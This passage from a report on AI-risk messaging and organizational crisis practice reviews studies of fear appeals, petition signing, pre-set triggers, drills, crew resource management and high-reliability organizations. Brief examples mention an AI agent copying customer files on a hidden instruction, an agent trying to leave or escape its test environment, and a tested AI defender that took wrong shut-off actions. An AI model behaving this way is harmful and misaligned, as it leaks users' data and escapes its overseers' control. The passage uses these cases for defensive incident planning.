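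Support for a six-month pause in some AI development, by contrast, rose most among people who read the fearful article. People who felt afraid supported a pause more, and people who felt hopeful supported it less. Perhaps a pause appeals to people who want the danger to stop, and a regulator to people who think someone can manage it. Campaigners therefore have to decide what they want people to support before they choose a tone.

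The dial tests suggest that people can support rules without expecting a catastrophe. Participants in the first round favoured six policies, such as mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future disasters. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In Witte's terms, these people doubted the response rather than the threat, and more frightening stories would not have helped.

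*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, similarly found that whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended largely on whether they thought existing European Union rules went far enough. This is only an association, and the two answers express nearly the same opinion. Still, it suggests that explaining exactly what current law fails to cover may be more persuasive than describing the danger again.

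### What makes people sign?

The largest study of how messages affect both opinion and willingness to act concerns jobs rather than extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. All then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org.

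Without any statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered these shares.

| What the politician predicted and promised | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring new jobs and higher productivity, and the government will promote it. | −2.6 | −3.0 |
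| The future is uncertain, and the government will both promote AI and protect workers. | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| AI will destroy jobs and worsen conditions, and the government will protect workers. | +6.7 | No significant change |

The second row is the most informative. The balanced statement made people want more from politicians but also made them less willing to sign. The pessimistic statement had a large effect on opinion, but the researchers detected no effect on willingness to sign. A campaigner who measured only opinion would have considered both statements successful.

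Battiston and colleagues found that the drop in willingness to sign came mostly from people without settled views. The statements may have left these people less sure which side they were on. Another possibility, which the study did not test, is that a politician's promise to deal with a problem gives people a reason to leave it alone. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in opinion between the groups.

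Across the whole study, about 43% of people said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey, and signing meant going to another website, which must have put some people off. But real campaigns have the same problem, because people usually read about a danger in one place and have to act somewhere else.

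Researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the study cannot show whether any statement changed action. Such a test would be very hard because so few people sign. If a message raises willingness to sign by 3 percentage points and one in 14 of those additional people signs, it adds only about 0.2 points to a signing rate of 3%. An experiment would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, which helps explain why researchers keep measuring intentions.

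Johanna also measured only intentions. Both the hopeful and the fearful article made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risks within six months. People who felt more hope or fear reported stronger intentions. If people follow through on conversations as rarely as they do on petitions, this slight increase would lead to very few additional conversations.

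Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which subjects would move Americans most. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages with 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and the risk of extinction. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups.

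This method is good at ranking messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. The lowest-ranked message might still move many people, or the highest-ranked hardly any. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. In that case, the strongest theme gives people something to do, but not what the campaign wants them to do.

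Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and found no support for them. Mentioning death may still weaken a message somewhat, since frightening messages that did so had a smaller average effect than those that didn't when measured the same day (0.16 against 0.34). Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that people find extinction hard to relate to their own lives.

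Most of the people behind this study work for organizations with a stake in the answer. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk, and the paper argues that AI laws won't pass without public pressure. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because this might create demand for rules that reduce all of the risks.

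That may not work even if their ranking is right. People worried about jobs will ask for retraining or a tax on robots, and a legislature could grant both without limiting dangerous models. Campaigners who talk about one danger to prevent another may also lose the public's trust if they are found out. Engagious tried a script that avoids some of this by presenting each danger openly and matching the remedies to the dangers. It began with present problems, moved on to the real incident, and then turned to the risk of catastrophe and the rules that would reduce it.

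### Would the same messages move executives, engineers and officials?

None of these AI experiments specifically recruited people who run companies, build models or write rules, and results from the public may not apply to them. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the average effect of fear appeals differed even between samples of university students (0.34) and samples of the general population (0.14).

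Executives and engineers have also heard the warnings many times. If the small expert group at Harvard was typical, another speech about extinction will change few of their minds. Officials hear from companies and campaigners who all want something from them, so they have good reason to discount a frightening briefing that a member of the public might believe.

Efficacy also means something different to people inside AI companies. A nurse may wonder whether calling her senator will achieve anything. An engineer who finds a dangerous ability in a model may know exactly how to fix it but lack the authority to delay the release. The executive with that authority may doubt that a delay would help if rivals carry on. Telling the engineer how to make the fix, or the executive how bad the danger is, would not address what is stopping them. König and colleagues found a related pattern in companies,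 where managers who expected a loss moved resources only if they felt moderately in control.

These people also have to act repeatedly, because keeping software secure means installing fixes week after week. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about half as well for repeated acts (0.21) as for single ones (0.43), such as signing a petition. An organization also needs several people to agree, and a message that frightens the chief executive into action may have no effect on the finance director.

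Two studies involved such people but asked different questions. Peters and colleagues published an interview-style study in 2014, also called *Threatening communication*, about how effective policymakers, politicians, scientists and advertising professionals believe fear appeals are. These beliefs affect which campaigns they approve, but do not show how they react to a warning themselves. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave the same survey experiment to AI researchers and the public. Participants imagined working at a technology company and believing that its largest model had come to have experiences of its own, then said how much they supported the project with or without safeguards. The study was not about risk to people, but researchers could adapt its design by describing a dangerous model to both groups, varying the remedy, and seeing whether the same version persuades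 both.

The best evidence on action comes from computer security. In 2014 Zakir Durumeric and colleagues studied the response to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. In an experiment involving about 150,000 vulnerable machines, they warned some operators before others. Those warned first fixed their machines at a rate nearly 50% higher than those not yet warned. The result fits Witte's model, since the danger was specific and the operators could install a fix. But the experiment compared a warning with no warning, so it couldn't show whether the wording mattered.

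A follow-up could test the wording on hospitals. Half of the IT managers would receive a notice describing a new flaw and what attackers could do with it. The other half's notice would add the steps for fixing the flaw, how long they take, and evidence that they stop the attack. Two days later, researchers would count how many hospitals had installed the fix. If the fuller notice raised the share from 30% to 45%, about 160 hospitals in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

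Researchers could run a similar test with officials, since the US has more than 7,000 state legislators, and check whether they went on to sponsor a bill. Too few companies build the most capable models for such a test, so the evidence on them will have to come from studying particular decisions, for example by finding out which warning reached a chief executive before a delay and who had told the company that a delay would work.

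## What helps an organization keep acting well under threat?

A warning may persuade a chief executive quickly, but the organization then has to act well for weeks. It can prepare by deciding in advance what will trigger action, rehearsing, training junior staff to challenge their seniors, letting the people who know most make the decisions, and dividing large problems into parts it can finish. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from cockpits, hospitals and laboratories, so their value against AI dangers is inferred.

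### Deciding triggers in advance

A pre-set trigger is a rule, written during a calm period, that specifies what to do when a given condition is met. It mainly addresses paralysis, because nobody has to argue under pressure about whether a danger is serious enough to act on. Following the rule also protects people from blame, so they have less reason to make defensive decisions.

To write one, managers choose a danger, compare the possible responses, work out when each is worth its cost, and name someone to decide. Take the online shop that loses $40,000 for each day offline and would lose $2 million in a break-in. Suppose that any closure also costs it $5,000 in abandoned orders, and that the chance of a break-in is 5% a day once a working attack is public. Staying open then costs about $4,170 an hour on average. Closing costs about $1,670 an hour plus the $5,000, so it is cheaper if the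 fix will take more than two hours. The rule could be:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | A flaw lets outsiders run commands on the shop's web server, and a working attack is public or criminals are already using one. |
| Action | Start installing the fix. If it will take more than two hours, take the website offline now, but leave email and the warehouse system running. |
| Who decides | The security manager on duty, without asking the directors. If she does not answer within 15 minutes, the duty engineer decides. |
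| Review | Every six hours while the site is offline, the manager checks whether closing still helps. The directors review the rule twice a year and after each use. |

The two-hour limit depends on the 5% estimate. If the estimate were 2% a day, staying open would cost no more per hour than closing, and the shop would never recover the $5,000.

In June 2026 the US government adopted a similar rule, CISA's *BOD 26-04*, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the others. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would allow. The shortest deadline is three days, the same time CISA gave agencies to fix the PHP flaws in October. Permission to postpone may help an overloaded team as much as the deadline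 does.

According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA issued the directive partly because AI is uncovering more flaws and leaving less time to fix them. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier directive also set deadlines but did not penalize agencies that missed them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. It is too early to know whether agencies now fix flaws faster.

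The best evidence that preset triggers help comes from studies of individuals. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as "if it is Monday at six, I will go for a run". People who made such plans came closer to their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Written instructions also help teams in emergencies. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through simulated crises such as cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. However, doctors already knew the right steps for those crises, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has seen before.

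A trigger also needs a condition that people can recognize. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026; "super intelligence" here means advanced AI) advises developers to set severity criteria before an AI agent does something its operator did not intend. But the agencies list severity scores among the areas that still need work.

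They also recommend enforcing some responses automatically, which saves time but can produce overreaction. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as defenders in simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by stronger models, shut something off in all 40 of its test episodes and took at least one wrong action in 33 of them. It correctly identified the real threat but checked trusted evidence about its target before only 37.5% of its actions. A company that automates a response should therefore require that check before the response is triggered.

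### Drills and rehearsed roles

Drills address haste and the loss of roles that Weick described at Mann Gulch. The organizer picks a scenario, gives each person a role and a deputy, and starts a timed exercise. New information, some of it wrong, arrives as it would in a real attack. Afterwards the team discusses what went badly, changes the plan, and later repeats the drill. In the simplest version, a tabletop exercise, people only talk through what they would do.

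Some drills should include a problem the usual plan cannot solve. If threat makes people repeat what they have practised most, a team that rehearses only one response may become more rigid. The insurance company's team could have rehearsed a theft that continued after everyone had reset their passwords. Its head might then have thought of switching off the AI agent.

*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organizations in the 2026 ISACA survey had run no exercise to rehearse for AI incidents, and only 3% had mature written procedures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes sample plans and a table of who does what. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks such plans third for cost-effectiveness, but the ranking doesn't measure results.

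Before it runs a drill or faces an attack, a company has to decide how much its AI systems should record. Microsoft points out that these systems often keep few records, to protect privacy, so investigators may be unable to find out what a user saw or what data a model accessed.

In January 2026 Tuscano and Disso published *A Practical Incident-Response Framework for Generative AI Systems*, one of the few evaluations of a plan made for AI. They sorted incidents into six recurring types, wrote a plan for handling them, had AI security practitioners review it, and tested it in controlled simulations. Agreement between raters was 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The plan scored 86.4 out of 100 for usability, compared with about 68 for a typical product.

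These numbers show that people can understand the plan and apply it consistently, but not whether it is the right response. More importantly, Tuscano and Disso also found that incidents took less time to resolve than with baseline procedures. But the tests were simulations, without the fear and surprise of a real attack.

Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared births at a hospital in Bristol, England, before and after all maternity staff began regular emergency training with drills. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000, and the rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed. When researchers introduced similar training in 12 Scottish maternity units, they found no clear improvement. The effect of drills probably depends on how well an organization runs them.

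### Crew resource management

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management (CRM), which trains junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. The training addresses two parts of threat rigidity, since a captain who invites objections takes in more information and shares more control.

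Crews first learn how rank and stress interfere with communication. Junior members practise stating a concern, proposing an action and asking for a decision. If the captain ignores them, they repeat the warning more firmly and, as a last resort, take over. Captains practise asking for opinions before giving their own. The crew then handles an emergency in a simulator and discusses it afterwards with an instructor.

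A junior security analyst with this training might tell her manager, "I'm worried that the resets aren't working. Files leave each time a claim form arrives. I suggest we switch off the agent. Do you agree?" This is harder to overlook than a remark that something seems odd, and the manager has to answer it.

Several meta-analyses have found that crew resource management (CRM) training changes behaviour. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Participants rated the training about 4 out of 5. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute medical care. Training improved behaviour by 1.25 standard deviations and knowledge by 1.05, but attitudes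 by only 0.22. There was not enough evidence to say whether patients did better. Delise et al. (2010) also found benefits in 21 studies of team training in general.

Evidence that crew resource management training prevents accidents is much weaker. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 accounts of the training and concluded that its true impact was still unknown. Accidents are so rare that the effect is hard to test. If one flight in two million crashes and training halves that rate, an experiment would need about 90 million flights with trained crews and as many without to detect the difference. The effect should be easier to measure in hospitals, where patients come to harm far more often. O'Dea and colleagues called for longer studies across several hospitals.

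Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that crew resource management (CRM) can ease rigid responses. Their argument rests on a synthesis of earlier research, not on an experiment comparing trained and untrained teams under threat. Kamphuis's study of officer cadets comes closest to one. His training protected teamwork under threat, but it taught members what each of them knew and did, not how to challenge a leader.

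### High reliability organizations

High reliability organizations do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts dates research on them to the mid-1980s, when she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began working at Berkeley. Karl Weick soon joined them. The Berkeley group studied nuclear power, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers.

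*High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's list of features these researchers thought such organizations share. Leaders put avoiding serious failures first, several independent checks guard against each error, and the people closest to a problem have the authority to respond. Later work by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe added habits such as treating small failures as warnings and distrusting simple explanations.

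To counter centralization and narrowed attention, an organization can shift authority in an emergency and encourage people to report mistakes. Managers give orders in normal conditions. When something goes wrong, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and returns to the managers once the danger is over. In a well-known example, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to praise the sailor, which showed the rest of the crew that reporting a mistake was safe.

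An AI company could let any engineer stop a test if they see an agent trying to leave its test environment, then thank the engineer even if the alarm was false. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. They advise developers to set criteria for both near-misses and incidents, because both can reveal weak controls.

The evidence that these principles prevent accidents is weak, because researchers drew them from organizations already known to be successful. Suppose that 80 of 100 hazardous companies let experts decide, that this has no effect on safety, and that ten of the 100 have a disaster. A researcher who studies only the 90 survivors will find the practice in about 72 of them and may conclude that it kept them safe. But about eight of the ten failures will have had it too. A fair test would record which companies let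 experts decide, then wait to see which have accidents.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings on high-reliability organizations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, partly because reliability is different from safety. An AI agent that copies customer files whenever it reads a hidden instruction to do so is reliable but unsafe. Schulman (2021) suggests that some situations, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, are so uncertain that reliability may not make sense as a standard. An aircraft carrier's crew can see whether a plane has landed safely, but an AI company may not know which of a new model's behaviours will matter.

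### Small wins

In a 1984 article, Weick proposed dealing with problems that seem too large to solve through small wins, which are concrete, finished results of moderate importance. He argued that people who see a problem as enormous become too agitated to think clearly and fall back on familiar responses, or feel helpless and do nothing. A small win requires less of people and lets them see that their actions work, which may protect them from helplessness.

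Weick used the example of counting 1,000 sheets of paper amid interruptions. If a person has a 0.1% chance of losing count at each sheet, they have about a 37% chance of reaching 1,000 without a mistake. Someone who makes stacks of 100 has about a 90% chance of finishing each stack without a mistake, and has to recount at most one stack after an interruption.

To use the method, a team lists the parts of a problem, picks one it can finish within weeks, completes it and shows people the result. It then uses what it learned to choose the next part. The bank that installs security updates once a month could begin by updating one unimportant system on the day each fix comes out. If nothing breaks, it could add a second. This may also help with routine rigidity, because nobody has to start by persuading the committee to give up its monthly meeting.

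Weick supported the idea of small wins with cases, including the early years of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose first head began by suing three cities over water pollution. These cases show how a small win can attract support, but Weick chose them because they fit. Bandura and Schunk (1981) tested a related idea on 40 children who were weak at arithmetic. They asked some children to finish six pages in each of seven sessions and others to finish all 42 pages by the end. The children with the nearer goals learned more and became more confident, while the distant goal had no detectable benefit. The children's small goals added up to the whole task, which may not be true of an organization's small wins.

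An organization can also pursue small wins instead of the large action a problem requires. Suppose a hospital has 200 security flaws. One, an old patient-record system, accounts for half the risk, and the other 199 share the rest equally. A team that fixes ten small flaws a week will have fixed 95% of the flaws after 19 weeks but removed less than half of the risk. Its weekly reports will look excellent, and managers may think the worst is over. Weick himself accepted that small wins do not add up neatly to a fixed goal.

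The hospital could measure progress by how much risk it has removed and, before starting the easy fixes, set a date and budget for replacing the old system. It could also give the replacement to a separate unit, as the newspaper did with its online venture, so that the weekly list does not take up all its staff. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a test result every month achieves a series of small wins, but it still has to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

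### Where the practices conflict

A fixed trigger for action protects against hesitation, but it can become the kind of routine that threatened organizations cling to. Trent (2026), in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, complains that written procedures still assume a person reads each alert, isolates a machine and restores it from a backup. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that old plans fail when AI makes their assumptions false.

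This objection does not apply equally to every danger. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that criminals who automate break-ins with AI agents exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets. An old plan can work if the team carries it out faster, so CISA recommends naming people authorized to take containment steps that the organization has already approved and tested. An AI agent that escapes from its own developer's tests is less familiar, and a plan written for human intruders may not cover it.

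Organizations can use triggers to act quickly while limiting how often people may repeat the triggered action. For example, a team could reset passwords once, and hold an open discussion if files are still leaving an hour later. The insurance company's team had no such limit and began a second round of resets. The limit belongs in the written plan, because people under threat are unlikely to think of it.

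Spreading authority slows decisions when it means consulting more people. In the Belgian experiment, asking for opinions helped only when the fire was unfamiliar. PHP's developers waited for consensus and left a dangerous flaw unfixed for two years. Microsoft recommends one clear commander, who need not be the top expert, because someone has to turn the experts' advice into a decision.

Spreading authority can also make a response faster, if one person can act without asking anyone. The sailor, for example, did not need a committee's approval to report his tool. A company could let many people stop a dangerous system but only a few restart it. This would fit the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to verify that containment works before letting agents resume.

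Letting many people stop an AI system leads to more false alarms. Suppose 50 engineers can each switch off an AI agent, and each does so wrongly on one day in 100. They will cause a needless stop every two days on average. If each stop costs $1,000, the arrangement costs $500 a day, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least one $2 million accident every 11 years. If a stop would shut down a hospital's emergency room or a payments network, the company should give the power to fewer people and make sure one of them is always on duty.
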